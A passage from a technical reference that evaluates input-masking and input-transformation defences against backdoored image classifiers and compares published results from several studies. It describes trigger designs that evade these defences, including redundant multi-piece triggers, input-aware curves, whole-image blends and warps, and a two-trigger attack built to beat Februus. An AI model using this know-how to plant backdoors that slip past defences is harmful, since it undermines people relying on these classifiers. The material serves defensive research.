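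An image can also look fine after filling and still get the wrong label. Near the default limit, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy counted visible artefacts in only 1.0% to 1.6% of clean ImageNet photographs, but clean accuracy in their main tests fell by nearly 5 points on average. A person checking the filled images would therefore miss many of the harmful fills.

The generator may also fit the data poorly. Februus avoids this by training its generator on images from the task, so every new task needs its own generator. Sun and colleagues left Februus out of their ImageNet tests because no suitable generator was available. A public generator saves that work but may have been trained on images of a different size or kind. In their work on CLIP, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy chose Telea's algorithm for small images partly because Stable Diffusion might introduce artefacts.

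The most serious failure for a defence is a fill that restores the trigger. If the trigger is a pair of black-framed glasses and the mask covers the lenses but leaves the arms visible, the most plausible completion is a pair of glasses. A better generator would be more likely to draw them, because it makes better use of the visible clues. As with local averages, a slightly larger mask reduces the risk but also removes some clean content.

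A generator could learn to redraw the trigger during training, because L_pixel rewards it for reproducing whatever the mask hid. This could happen if the defender's unlabelled images came from the same poisoned collection as the classifier's training data, since some of them would contain the trigger. Doan and colleagues assume clean images, which rules this out in their experiments but not for a defender who collects images from the web.

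## What masking costs on clean images

A masking defence usually can't detect which images carry a trigger, so it masks every image. Covering a trigger removes nothing useful, but on a clean image the mask usually hides part of the object, and the fill can itself bias the prediction, an effect called missingness bias.

In one of Sun and colleagues' tests of Februus on German road signs, which used a white 2 by 2 trigger and a low threshold, accuracy on clean signs fell from 98.5% to 45.0%, while the defended classifier was 91.5% accurate on attacked signs. The classifier, threshold and generator were the same for both kinds of image, so the gap must come from what the masks covered.

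The loss also varies by class. When Subramanya and colleagues applied the black square to ResNet50, accuracy on clean photographs of hot dogs fell from 78% to 36%, but accuracy on slot machines stayed at 92%. Slot machines may have more recognisable parts left when one is covered. These figures are rough because each class has only 50 photographs, but the defended model can clearly get most of a class wrong even when the average loss is modest.

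### The threshold trade-off

For Februus, a lower threshold means a larger mask. Sun and colleagues tried three thresholds on CIFAR-10 with a trigger of one coloured pixel, using both GradCAM++ and XGradCAM:

| Heatmap | Threshold | Clean accuracy | Recovered accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 93.7% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| GradCAM++ | 0.6 | 74.7% | 91.2% | 0.9% |
| GradCAM++ | 0.7 | 85.1% | 90.8% | 2.4% |
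| GradCAM++ | 0.8 | 90.8% | 66.0% | 29.5% |
| XGradCAM | 0.6 | 92.0% | 85.7% | 7.8% |
| XGradCAM | 0.7 | 92.8% | 78.5% | 16.2% |
| XGradCAM | 0.8 | 93.3% | 62.9% | 33.0% |

With GradCAM++, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 reduced clean accuracy by 5.7 points and raised recovered accuracy by 24.8 points. Lowering it again to 0.6 reduced clean accuracy by another 10.4 points and raised recovered accuracy by only 0.4. At 0.7 the mask evidently already covered the trigger in nearly every image, so a larger mask mostly removed more of the object.

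The effect of a masking threshold depends on the heatmap method. At a threshold of 0.6, the defence lowered clean accuracy by 19 points with GradCAM++ and by less than 2 with XGradCAM, presumably because GradCAM++ gives high values to a wider area.

The best threshold also depends on the trigger. Lowering the GradCAM++ threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 raised recovered accuracy from 75.7% to 87.1% for a white 3 by 3 patch, but barely raised it for the single-pixel trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell how much lowering the threshold would help.

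### Independent tests of Februus

In the original experiments, Februus lost between 0.1 and 1.7 points of clean accuracy. Other researchers who ran it lost far more. In each of the tests below, the attack had succeeded on every triggered image before the defence:

| Test | Network | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Doan and colleagues | Six convolutional layers | 90.8% → 90.2% | 0.25% |
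| CIFAR-10, Noppel and colleagues | ResNet20 | 92.1% → 84.8% | 6.6% |
| Faces, Doan and colleagues | VGG16 | 91.9% → 91.8% | 0.0% |
| Faces, Sun and colleagues (XGradCAM) | VGG16 | 91.5% → 81.3% | 17.7% |
| Faces, Sun and colleagues (XGradCAM) | ResNet50 | 95.5% → 65.5% | 5.8% |

Architecture explains part of the gap. On faces, accuracy fell 30 points with ResNet50 and 10 with VGG16, the type of network used in the original experiment. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues found that Februus worked well on the original shallow network and less well on deeper ones, which fits the loss on ResNet20. But architecture doesn't explain the 10-point loss on VGG16, which is even harder to explain because Sun and colleagues used the generators that Doan and colleagues had released.

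The saliency method is one possible explanation, since Sun and colleagues replaced the original Grad-CAM. Their two replacements gave similar clean accuracy on faces. With GradCAM++, it was 63.1% for ResNet50 and 80.5% for VGG16. It is unclear how the original Grad-CAM would have compared.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on how the masking threshold is tuned. Doan and colleagues set their thresholds to keep this loss below 2%, whereas Sun and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest average of clean and recovered accuracy for each attack. That average weights the two equally, as if half of all incoming images carried a trigger, so a threshold can be chosen despite a large clean loss. None of the GradCAM++ thresholds tried in the one-pixel test would have met the 2% limit, and one high enough to meet it would probably have left recovered accuracy below 66%.

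Tuning can't fully explain the worse results in the later tests either. Changing the threshold should trade clean accuracy against attack success, but the later tests were worse on both. The heatmaps may have been less precise, or the triggers harder to cover. On CIFAR-10, for example, Noppel and colleagues used a trigger with a quarter of the area of the original flower.

BDMAE's reported losses have been reproduced more closely. Yu and colleagues tested it on models with five different backdoors and found average losses in clean accuracy of 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, 0.8 on German road signs and 5.4 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Sun and colleagues had reported losses of 0.6 and 0.1 points on the first two datasets and 5.6 on a different set of ten ImageNet classes. BDMAE uses the same settings for every dataset, so its original results didn't depend on tuning for each one.

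Noppel and colleagues also ran Februus on models trained to keep the trigger out of the heatmap. Februus lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points, but attack success stayed at 100%.

### The break-even share of triggered images

Whether a loss is worth accepting depends on how many incoming images carry a trigger. Let p be that share and c the clean accuracy that the defence loses. Let g be the accuracy it gains on triggered images, meaning recovered accuracy with the defence minus recovered accuracy without it. The defence produces more correct labels overall when

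p * g > (1 − p) * c

Solving for p gives the break-even share:

p* = c / (c + g)

For BDMAE with the Large autoencoder on ImageNet100, c is 12.8 points and g is 73.7, so p* is 12.8 / 86.5, or 14.8%.

| Defence and test | c | g | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDMAE, CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 90.2 | 0.7% |
| BDMAE, faces | 2.6 | 91.8 | 2.8% |
| BDMAE, ImageNet100 | 12.8 | 73.7 | 14.8% |
| Februus with XGradCAM, faces, VGG16 | 10.2 | 75.6 | 11.9% |
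| Februus with XGradCAM, faces, ResNet50 | 30.0 | 89.5 | 25.1% |
| Black square, ViT-Base | 4.2 | 44.6 | 8.6% |
| Black square, PatchConv | 4.4 | 22.2 | 16.5% |
| Black square, CaiT | 15.4 | 51.0 | 23.2% |

The black-square rows use only clean images from the source classes, because the attack targeted those classes. The CaiT figure may be too high because it relies on the 2022 results, and the 2024 version reports a lower overall clean accuracy for CaiT before the defence.

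PatchConv lost about as much clean accuracy as ViT-Base, but its break-even share was almost twice as high. The attack on PatchConv was weaker, and the model already classified 44.8% of triggered images correctly, so the defence had fewer errors to fix.

The loss of clean accuracy can also depend on the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's region-by-region defence raised clean accuracy by as much as 4.9 points and lowered it by as much as 13.3, depending on the backdoored network. The largest loss was on a network with a patch trigger meant to cause any wrong label rather than a particular one. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy don't explain why that network lost the most.

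A defender can measure c on labelled clean images but can't measure g without the trigger. However, recovered accuracy rarely exceeds the undefended model's clean accuracy, so using the clean accuracy in place of g gives a rough lower limit on p*. For BDMAE on ImageNet100, the limit is 12.8 / (12.8 + 82.3), or 13.5%, close to the measured value.

The formula can also compare two settings of one defence. In the one-pixel test, lowering the GradCAM++ threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 raises overall accuracy if more than about 19% of images carry a trigger, but lowering it from 0.7 to 0.6 does so only if more than 96% do.

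All this assumes that the model has a backdoor. If the probability of that is q, then q * p must exceed p*, because masking lowers accuracy about as much on a model without a backdoor, where it has nothing to correct. Sun and colleagues measured a loss of 0.5 points for BDMAE on clean CIFAR-10 models, almost the same as on backdoored ones. If a defender puts the chance of a backdoor at 10% and expects 5% of images to carry the trigger if there is one, q * p is 0.5%, which is below p* even for BDMAE on CIFAR-10.

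### Errors of unequal harm

Counting errors equally understates the value of a defence when an attack does more damage than an ordinary mistake. If an error on a triggered image is H times as harmful as one on a clean image, the break-even share becomes

p* = c / (c + H * g)

With H = 10, the figure for BDMAE on ImageNet100 falls from 14.8% to 1.7%. By the same formula, if one image in 1,000 carries a trigger, BDMAE reduces total harm only when H is above about 7 on CIFAR-10 and about 174 on ImageNet100.

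The size of H depends on the application. At a door with face recognition, an employee the system fails to recognise can try again, but a trigger that lets an intruder pass as an employee defeats the purpose of the lock. For a car, H may be close to 1, because missing a stop sign is equally dangerous whether a mask hid the lettering on a clean sign or a sticker triggered the backdoor.

The errors on triggered images can differ in harm as well. Suppose the target label is H times as harmful as any other wrong label, and let a be the fall in attack success. The defence then prevents harm of

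H * a − (a − g)

for every 100 triggered images, where a − g is the increase in other wrong labels. Take the two imaginary defences from the stop-sign example near the start of this reference. Covering the patch cut attack success by 93 points and restored 87 labels per 100 signs, while smearing the image cut it by 97 and restored 35. With H = 1, covering is far better. Once H exceeds 14, smearing prevents more harm on triggered images, although it leaves most of the signs with a wrong label. Its clean loss would probably be larger, which could still decide the matter against it.

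### Masking only flagged images

A detector that chooses which images to mask can reduce the cost considerably. Suppose it flags a share t of triggered images and a share f of clean ones. If the flagged clean images lose accuracy at the average rate, then

p* = f * c / (f * c + t * g)

SentiNet caught about 96% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 5% of clean images. A detector with those rates would lower BDMAE's break-even share on ImageNet100 from 14.8% to about 0.8%.

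That estimate is probably too optimistic, because false alarms are not a random sample of clean images. A detector is most likely to flag a clean image when the classifier's prediction depends on one small region, and masking that region is especially likely to change the prediction.

Results from Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy point the same way. Their defence leaves an image alone unless filling some region changes its label, so a false alarm means that a fill has already changed the label of a clean image. Across four attacks, the false-positive rate was 2.9% to 6.2% and the loss of clean accuracy 1.9 to 5.6 points. On average, the loss was about nine tenths of the false-positive rate, which suggests that most false alarms ended in a wrong label. (The match is inexact, since in one test the loss was slightly larger than the false-positive rate.)

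In the worst case, the classifier mislabels every clean image that the detector flags. At SentiNet's rates, this would lower clean accuracy on ImageNet100 by 3.8 points. The break-even share would then be 5.1%, still about a third of the share for masking every image.

Selective processing also lets missed triggers through. Yu and colleagues tested two defences that regenerate images instead of masking them. DataElixir regenerates only the images its detector flags, and ZIP regenerates every image. On CIFAR-10, DataElixir lost an average of 1.0 point of clean accuracy and ZIP lost 13.9, while their recovered accuracy was similar, at 68.9% and 71.7%. On Imagenette, with a faint noise overlay as the trigger, DataElixir kept clean accuracy at 86.2%, but 96.7% of triggered images still got the target label.

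Yu and colleagues attribute such failures to triggered images that the detector missed. That explanation fits the Imagenette result but not the result on German road signs with a patch trigger, where attack success fell to 2.5% and recovered accuracy was only 41.7%. With attack success that low, the defence must have processed nearly all of the triggered signs, so the problem there was the regeneration.

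Choosing which images to process doesn't necessarily save time. DataElixir, which does this, took 15.3 seconds per Imagenette image, compared with 1.0 second for ZIP and 0.2 seconds for BDMAE, though a faster detector could change that.

Some detectors would suit a defender who sees only labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes TeCo, which needs no clean images. It applies common image corruptions and checks how consistent the label stays. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) presents a detector for vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other models to use. The detector covers more and more of the image and tracks how those numbers change. Its detection and false-alarm rates barely changed when the share covered ranged from 50% to 90%. Covering the image in larger blocks reduced false alarms but missed slightly more triggers.

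### Smaller masks

Shrinking the mask doesn't weaken the defense as long as the mask still covers the trigger. Sun and colleagues tested BDMAE with and without its rule against masking more than a quarter of the patches. On ImageNet100 with one of the icon triggers, the rule raised clean accuracy from 62.9% to 69.4% and recovered accuracy from 61.0% to 71.4%. Attack success stayed below 1% either way. Without the rule, the larger masks removed parts of the object from triggered images as well as clean ones.

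Beyond that point the trade-off returns, as it did when Februus's threshold rose from 0.7 to 0.8 with GradCAM++. A smaller mask can also gain little accuracy on clean images. The size of the black square barely affected ViT-Base's accuracy on them, so a smaller square would risk missing the trigger for almost no benefit.

### Training on masked images

When Subramanya and colleagues trained ViT-Base on images with blocked regions, its accuracy on clean source-class images with the black square rose by 3.2 points. But accuracy without the square also rose, from 77.4% to 79.8%, so most of the improvement came from a more accurate model. The accuracy lost to masking fell only from 4.2 to 3.4 points, a difference of four images out of 500, which could easily be chance.

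## Why masking fails against distributed triggers

Masking works best when the trigger sits in one small region, but the attacker chooses the trigger and can pick one that doesn't. Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *A4O*, group existing triggers by image-processing technique, into patches, blends, warps and added signals. For masking, the layout of the trigger matters more, because each layout breaks a different assumption:

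| Layout | Example | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| One patch | A sticker on a stop sign | None if the patch is small. A large patch leaves too little of the object to classify |
| Several separate pieces | A small checkerboard in each corner | One mask can cover the whole trigger |
| Irregular pattern that differs in each image | Coloured curves | The trigger has a simple shape and looks the same every time |
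| Blend over the whole image | A cartoon at 10% opacity | Most pixels are free of the trigger |
| Warp or other change with no added pixels | A slight bending of the picture | The trigger is something that a mask can remove |

### A trigger in four pieces

Suppose a trigger has four pieces, each of which adds 4 points to the target label's score, and the target label needs 3 extra points to beat the true label. With every piece visible, the trigger adds 16 points. If a defence hides three of the pieces, the remaining one still adds 4 points, so the classifier still outputs the target label.

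If there are k pieces worth a points each and the target needs n points, the defence has to hide enough pieces, h, that

(k − h) * a < n

With k = 4 pieces, a = 4 points per piece and n = 3, the mask must hide all four pieces (h = 4). If each piece added only 1 point, the whole trigger would still win with 4 points, but hiding two pieces would stop it. Splitting a trigger therefore protects it only when the pieces are redundant, so that a few are enough to change the prediction.

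Redundant pieces are also hard to find, because hiding any one of them leaves the label unchanged. In this example, covering two or three at once doesn't change the label either, and a photograph with 50 regions has 230,300 sets of four. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, however, expect their region-by-region search to catch a trigger whose pieces work together, since removing some can weaken the rest enough to change the label.

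Each extra mask also hides more of the picture. If every mask in the example lowered the true label's score by 1 point, four masks would lower it by 4. The target label, which had been 3 points behind, would then be 1 point ahead even with no trigger visible.

How redundant the pieces of a trigger are depends on how the attacker trained the network. Vu and colleagues put single pieces on some training images and keep the correct labels, so that the network learns to respond only to the full combination. In the ten-patch attack in *PASTA*, by contrast, any one patch was enough to activate the backdoor.

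### Why masking can't isolate a whole-image trigger

Now suppose that the trigger covers the whole image evenly and adds T points to the target. The object also fills the image, and its evidence puts the true label n points ahead of the target. Masking a fraction f of the image leaves

- (1 − f) * T points from the trigger
- (1 − f) * n points of lead for the true label

If T is larger than n, the classifier chooses the target class at every value of f, because masking removes the trigger and the object at the same rate. If the object fills only the middle of the image, the defence can hide the background with little loss of accuracy, but part of the trigger still lies over the object. Even if masking left the object's evidence intact, the defence would have to hide more than 81% of the image when T = 16 and n = 3.

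Replacing every pixel would remove the trigger but leave nothing to classify or to guide an inpainting model. The defences replace far less of the image. BDMAE masks at most a quarter of the patches, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy skip any single region larger than a quarter of the image.

Real networks don't simply add up points like this, and a whole-image trigger can stop working before it is completely removed. As Vu and colleagues gradually weakened three kinds of trigger (a warp, a blend and a sharpening filter), attack success fell. However, they weakened each trigger across the whole image at once, which a mask can't do.

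### Patterns close to the original trigger

The four-piece example assumes that part of a trigger can activate the backdoor, and there is some indirect evidence that real backdoors are this tolerant. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li searched for working triggers and found a continuous range of patterns, many of which worked more often than the original. For a checkerboard trigger, the range included the inverted checkerboard, with every pixel's colour swapped, and some patterns between the two.

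If a backdoor accepts that much variation, the visible part of a half-covered trigger may well activate it too. This is an inference, because the searches covered only complete 3 by 3 patterns. If correct, it would help explain why a mask that overlaps the trigger doesn't always stop the trigger from working.

### Two-piece triggers and large patches

Februus worked well against a trigger in two pieces. On the face dataset, Doan and colleagues used it to reduce attack success from 100% to 0.32%. Recovered accuracy was 91.42%, and clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

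A heatmap has an advantage here over a region-by-region search because it scores the whole image in one pass and can highlight both pieces. But the pieces must contribute similar amounts for both to be removed. At the 0.7 threshold Doan and colleagues used for faces, a piece that reaches only 60% of the heatmap's peak stays in the image.

*HaS-Nets* (Ali, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that exploits this weakness. The attack ties each of two triggers to a different target label and trains the network to return the first label when both triggers are present. The heatmap then highlights mainly the first trigger. After Februus removes it, the second trigger is still in the image and produces the second target label. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the attack succeeded against Februus 91.2% of the time with about 1% of the training images poisoned.

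A single large patch causes a different problem. Doan and colleagues enlarged the Post-it note on German road signs and found that accuracy began to fall once the note covered more than 14% of the image. At 25% coverage, accuracy was 80.61%, compared with 96.64% in their main test. Attack success was only 1.93%, so Februus evidently still found the trigger. Accuracy fell because the note covered so much of the sign that the generator could only guess what was underneath.

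Doan and colleagues argue that people would easily notice a trigger this large. Their argument is fair for a sticker on a street sign, but weaker when nobody looks at the images.

Up to a point, a larger patch can be easier to remove. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy enlarged a CIFAR-10 trigger from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 pixels, attack success after their defence fell from 3.30% to 0.55%. The larger trigger still covered less than 5% of the image, well below the size the defence would skip.

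### Corners and irregular curves

Sun and colleagues tested two trigger layouts that don't fit in a small rectangle. One puts a 3 by 3 checkerboard in each corner of the image. Only a rectangle as large as the image can contain all four, so PatchCleanser's guarantee can't apply. On German road signs, the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time against PatchCleanser's original rule and 94.0% of the time against the majority-vote variant. Two small masks can cover at most two corners, so the other two were evidently enough to activate the backdoor.

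Februus can mask several places at once and did better. On CIFAR-10, it recovered 63.7% of the labels with XGradCAM and 85.7% with GradCAM++, but GradCAM++ also reduced clean accuracy more, from 94.5% to 83.3%. BDMAE recovered at least 93% of the labels on road signs and lost no more than 2 points of clean accuracy.

The other attack, called input-aware, draws a different trigger for every image. On CIFAR-10 these are irregular coloured curves, often in several fragments. The next table compares the results with the same defences' averages on small patches:

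| Defence, CIFAR-10 | Recovered accuracy, small patches | Recovered accuracy, input-aware | Attack success, input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| Februus with XGradCAM | 87.0% | 29.9% | 68.1% |
| Februus with GradCAM++ | 91.0% | 55.8% | 35.9% |
| PatchCleanser, original rule | 43.9% | 25.6% | 73.8% |
| PatchCleanser, majority vote | 86.1% | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| BDMAE, Base | 90.8% | 81.8% | 10.5% |
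| BDMAE, Large | 91.1% | 80.0% | 13.0% |

BDMAE lost about 10 points of recovered accuracy, while Februus lost between 35 and 57. BDMAE scores each of its 196 patches separately and can mask any combination of them, so an irregular trigger shape is less of an obstacle. It also doesn't have to remove the whole trigger. Sun and colleagues show a dog image where BDMAE removed a red line but left a blue one, and the classifier still returned the correct label, so what remained of the trigger was evidently not enough to activate the backdoor.

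The defence is weaker on German road signs, where input-aware attacks still succeeded 21.4% of the time against the Base version and 27.4% against the Large one. Sun and colleagues describe their accuracy on all these attacks as consistently high, which is generous given these success rates.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also found input-aware triggers, which change from image to image, the hardest to defend against. On CIFAR-10, their defence reduced the attack success of these triggers from 98.12% to 16.34%, and that of a distributed trigger, which is split into separate pieces, from 88.21% to 2.03%. They suggest that the defence struggles with input-aware triggers because it rarely finds a match for a changing pattern among the regions it has stored, and because it has difficulty isolating the pattern by covering one region at a time.

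### What heatmaps show for invisible triggers

Ali and colleagues argue that Februus can't handle triggers too faint for a person to notice, because such triggers span the whole image. The heatmap would highlight much of the picture, leaving the generator too little to work from. They don't test this argument.

*An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* (Chen, 2024) describes an attack that runs a picture through a trained network, then strengthens the network's strong high-level features and weakens the weak ones. A second network draws a nearly identical picture that contains the altered features. The attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time on all three datasets.

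The Grad-CAM heatmaps for these pictures centred on the main object, much as they do for clean images, rather than spreading out. Chen gives only example heatmaps and doesn't report accuracy after Februus. If the examples are typical, Februus would cover part of the object and leave the rest of the altered picture in place. The outcome would be as bad as the one Ali and colleagues predict, but the defender would have no warning because the heatmap would look normal.

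Some triggers called "semantic" are easier to mask than this. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested VSSC, an attack whose trigger is a recognisable object added to the photograph. On ten ImageNet classes, they cut its success rate from 91.61% to 5.13%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.17% to 78.73%. An added object occupies a definite region, so it is a local trigger even if it looks natural.

Masking can work less well on faint triggers even when they are local. Sun and colleagues' "Blended" trigger is a barely visible patch of 15 by 15 random pixels in the lower right corner, covering less than 0.5% of a 224 by 224 image. Results on it therefore don't show how masking handles a trigger blended over a whole image. On faces, Februus recovered about 73% to 75% of the labels with this patch, compared with about 89% for visible patches. On ten ImageNet classes, BDMAE's Large version recovered 73.1%,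 compared with 83.7% for visible patches.

The same caution applies to the "Blended" results that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report. Their defence reduced attack success from 100% to 6.13% on CIFAR-10, but they describe the triggers in that comparison as 3 by 3 pixels. A defence that skips large regions couldn't remove a blend over the whole image by masking alone.

### Blends and warps over the whole image

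The most direct recent test is from October 2026. Yu and colleagues ran BDMAE against two whole-image blends and a warp, as well as ordinary patches. One blend was random noise at 20% opacity, and the other was a Hello Kitty cartoon at 10%. The warp was WaNet. Without a defence, every attack in this table had a success rate of about 99% or more:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10: attack success with BDMAE | CIFAR-10: recovered accuracy | Road signs: attack success with BDMAE | Road signs: recovered accuracy |
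|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 patch | 0.7% | 86.2% | 0.3% | 97.7% |
| Noise over the whole image | 30.5% | 30.1% | 17.7% | 55.0% |
| Cartoon over the whole image | 97.0% | 2.8% | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Warp | 57.3% | 32.6% | 14.6% | 77.2% |

BDMAE was close to useless against the cartoon trigger. Clean accuracy fell by less than 2 points on CIFAR-10 and less than 1 on road signs, so a defender who tested only on clean images would conclude that the defence was working well.

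If the trigger is equally strong everywhere, BDMAE's label score may show that something is wrong with the image but not where, because the label doesn't depend on which patches a trial hides. Suppose each of 25 trials hides three quarters of the patches, and the label changes in 20 of them. Every patch then scores about 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, whether it shows the object or the background.

Noise had a different effect from the cartoon. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell to 30.5%, but about 39% of the images received a label that was neither the true one nor the attacker's. BDMAE probably replaced enough of the noise to disrupt the trigger but left enough to make the images hard to classify. An autoencoder can't reproduce random noise, so noisy patches look suspicious, whereas the smooth shapes of a faint cartoon are easier to redraw.

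Yu and colleagues also used SSIM to measure how similar each image was before and after BDMAE. The average was 0.93 for clean images, 0.82 for those with the noise, 0.92 for those with a cartoon and 0.99 for those with the warp, so BDMAE changed warped images less than clean ones. Yu and colleagues explain that when BDMAE fails to locate a trigger, it leaves the image, including the trigger, largely unchanged.

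The 77.2% recovered on warped road signs is the main exception. If a warp has to be consistent over much of the picture to activate the backdoor, replacing a few patches could be enough to stop it. But this didn't carry over to the larger photographs in Imagenette, where the warp still succeeded about 98% of the time against BDMAE, judging from the average over all five attacks.

On Imagenette, where the cartoon was a blue elephant, BDMAE cut attack success from 84.4% to 0.7%, the opposite of what happened on the other two datasets, but it recovered only 42.7% of the labels. Yu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

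BDMAE was also unreliable on CLIP when Yu and colleagues tested it against BadCLIP, an attack that adds an invisible perturbation to the image. On Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, BDMAE reduced attack success from 98.3% to 35.6% and recovered 58.0% of the labels. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, it reduced attack success from 99.3% to 49.3% and recovered 49.0% of the labels. It also lowered clean accuracy by about 6 points on Caltech101 and 9 points on the breeds dataset.

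These results agree with the earlier tests of the black square, which barely reduced the success of most whole-image attacks. For triggers that cover the whole image, Sun and colleagues suggest transforming the image before running BDMAE. *BDFirewall* (2025) describes a defence that similarly fills in highly visible triggers and handles fainter patterns in a separate stage.

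## Correcting the input when no region can be singled out

A defence can alter the whole image without locating the trigger. It has to damage the trigger more than the object, so that the true class gets the highest score again. The methods range from mirroring the image, which takes almost no time, to rebuilding it with a generative model.

### Moving the trigger

A backdoor can depend on exactly where the trigger sits. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3 by 3 trigger in one corner, then moved the trigger in the test images. A shift of two or three pixels cut attack success from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the trigger's grey pixels also sharply weakened the attack, but brightening them made no difference.

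A defender who can't find the trigger can still move it by transforming the whole image. Li and colleagues tried mirroring the image, and also shrinking and padding it, a defence called ShrinkPad. They shrink a 32 by 32 image to 28 by 28 and place it at a random position inside a 32 by 32 frame. Only one of the 25 possible positions leaves a corner trigger in its original corner, and even there the trigger is slightly smaller.

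On a ResNet-34, mirroring cut the success rate of a corner patch and of a blended trigger from 100% to 0.8%, and lowered clean accuracy by no more than half a point. But a third attack, which keeps the correct labels on its poisoned training images, still succeeded 98.8% of the time. This is probably because that attack usually puts a small checkerboard in each corner, so a mirrored image has checkerboards in the same four places. ShrinkPad brought the success rates of all three attacks below 5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points. The comparison doesn't include recovered accuracy.

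Li and colleagues also worked out that an attacker could respond by applying random transformations to the poisoned images during training, so that the network learns to recognise the trigger in many positions and sizes. Yu and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, PhysicalBA. With ShrinkPad, the attack still succeeded 91.1% of the time on CIFAR-10, and the network correctly labelled only 17.5% of the triggered images.

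### How strong the transformation should be

Sun and colleagues compared weak and strong versions of ShrinkPad and of blurring. Their blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its eight neighbours. In the weak version a pixel keeps about 62% of its own value, and in the strong version about 20%. A trigger of one coloured pixel shows the difference clearly:

| Defence, CIFAR-10, one-pixel trigger | Clean accuracy | Recovered accuracy | Attack success |
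|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Weak blur | 92.0% | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Strong blur | 65.6% | 65.0% | 3.5% |
| Weak ShrinkPad | 91.5% | 44.7% | 51.3% |
| Strong ShrinkPad | 88.3% | 32.1% | 64.5% |
| BDMAE, Large | 93.1% | 90.8% | 0.6% |

Strong blur disables the trigger. The defended classifier is then about as accurate on triggered images as on clean ones, but it misclassifies a third of all images.

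Sun and colleagues conclude that a stronger transformation is more likely to disable a trigger but lowers clean accuracy more. This holds for blur but not for ShrinkPad on CIFAR-10, where the strong version was less effective against triggers and also lowered clean accuracy more. Averaged over all small patches, attack success was 45.0% with the weak version and 57.9% with the strong one.

These figures are also far worse than the 1.5% that Li and colleagues reported for a corner patch. One possible reason is that many training recipes shift and mirror the images at random, and a network trained that way may learn to respond to the trigger even after it has moved.

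The same settings gave very different results on other datasets. These are averages for the strong versions:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no defence | Blur: clean, recovered | ShrinkPad: clean, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| German road signs | 98.5% | 97.7%, 94.9% | 92.8%, 23.5% |
| Faces | 95.5% | 95.2%, 10.4% | 88.3%, 54.4% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 89.5% | 84.8%, 34.2% | 86.7%, 56.7% |

Blur worked almost as well as BDMAE on road signs, presumably because their bold shapes and colours remain recognisable after blurring. On faces it barely reduced accuracy, but it also did little to counter the backdoor, probably because the triggers were 15-by-15-pixel icons, far wider than the blur's window. A wider window would degrade both the icons and the faces more.

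Simple transformations sometimes match or beat a mask. Strong ShrinkPad recovered 80.6% of the labels against the irregular, image-specific curves on CIFAR-10, about the same as BDMAE. The weak version recovered 83.3% against the faint patch of random pixels on ten ImageNet classes, compared with 73.1% for BDMAE's Large version. Yu and colleagues got a similar result against BadCLIP's invisible perturbation on the everyday objects of Caltech101, where ShrinkPad recovered 91.0% of the labels and clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. But the same attack still succeeded 47.9% of the time on the cat and dog breeds.

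The defender has to choose the strength of the transformation without knowing the trigger, and one that is too weak can leave the attack working. With checkerboard triggers in the four corners of CIFAR-10 images, attack success was 98.6% after weak ShrinkPad and 6.1% after strong ShrinkPad.

### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion purification tries to repair the damage that a transformation does. A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. The defence adds some noise to the input, which should bury the trigger, and the model then removes it. In its simplest form the noisy image is

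x_noisy = √a * x + √(1 − a) * e

where x is the input, e is random noise and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the image survives.

DiffPure, the best-known version, was built to remove adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image too small for a person to see, rather than backdoor triggers. If a is 0.96, the image keeps 98% of its contrast, and the noise has a typical size of 0.2 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A perturbation that shifts each pixel by 0.03 disappears in that noise. A white patch on a dark background differs from its surroundings by nearly 1, about five times the noise, so it stays visible and the denoiser will probably reproduce it. Hiding the patch would take much more noise, which would also hide the details of the object.

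Sun and colleagues ran DiffPure on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Attack success was 16.2% with one sampling method and 15.6% with another, compared with less than 1% for BDMAE. Their explanation is that DiffPure suits imperceptible perturbations and leaves visible triggers partly intact.

Enlarging the images may have made triggers harder to remove. The public diffusion model works on images of 256 by 256 pixels, so Sun and colleagues enlarged each CIFAR-10 image eightfold in width and height, which turns a one-pixel trigger into a block of about 64 pixels. Noise averaged over 64 pixels is an eighth as strong as noise on one pixel, so the block is much easier to make out.

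DiffPure also altered facial features and lost the digits on some road signs. Sun and colleagues attribute its low clean accuracy to such changes.

### Putting more noise where the trigger may be

Sancdifi, a 2023 defence, falls between masking pixels and purifying the whole image. It computes a saliency map and turns it into a mask that controls the diffusion, so that the most salient pixels get the strongest noise. The diffusion model then restores the image. The defender doesn't need the backdoored network's parameters.

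Sancdifi adds enough noise to obscure a visible trigger while preserving detail in the rest of the image. But it relies on a saliency map to place the noise, so on a clean image the heaviest noise will often fall on the object. Yu and colleagues group Sancdifi with BDMAE and write that both struggle with triggers spread over the image.

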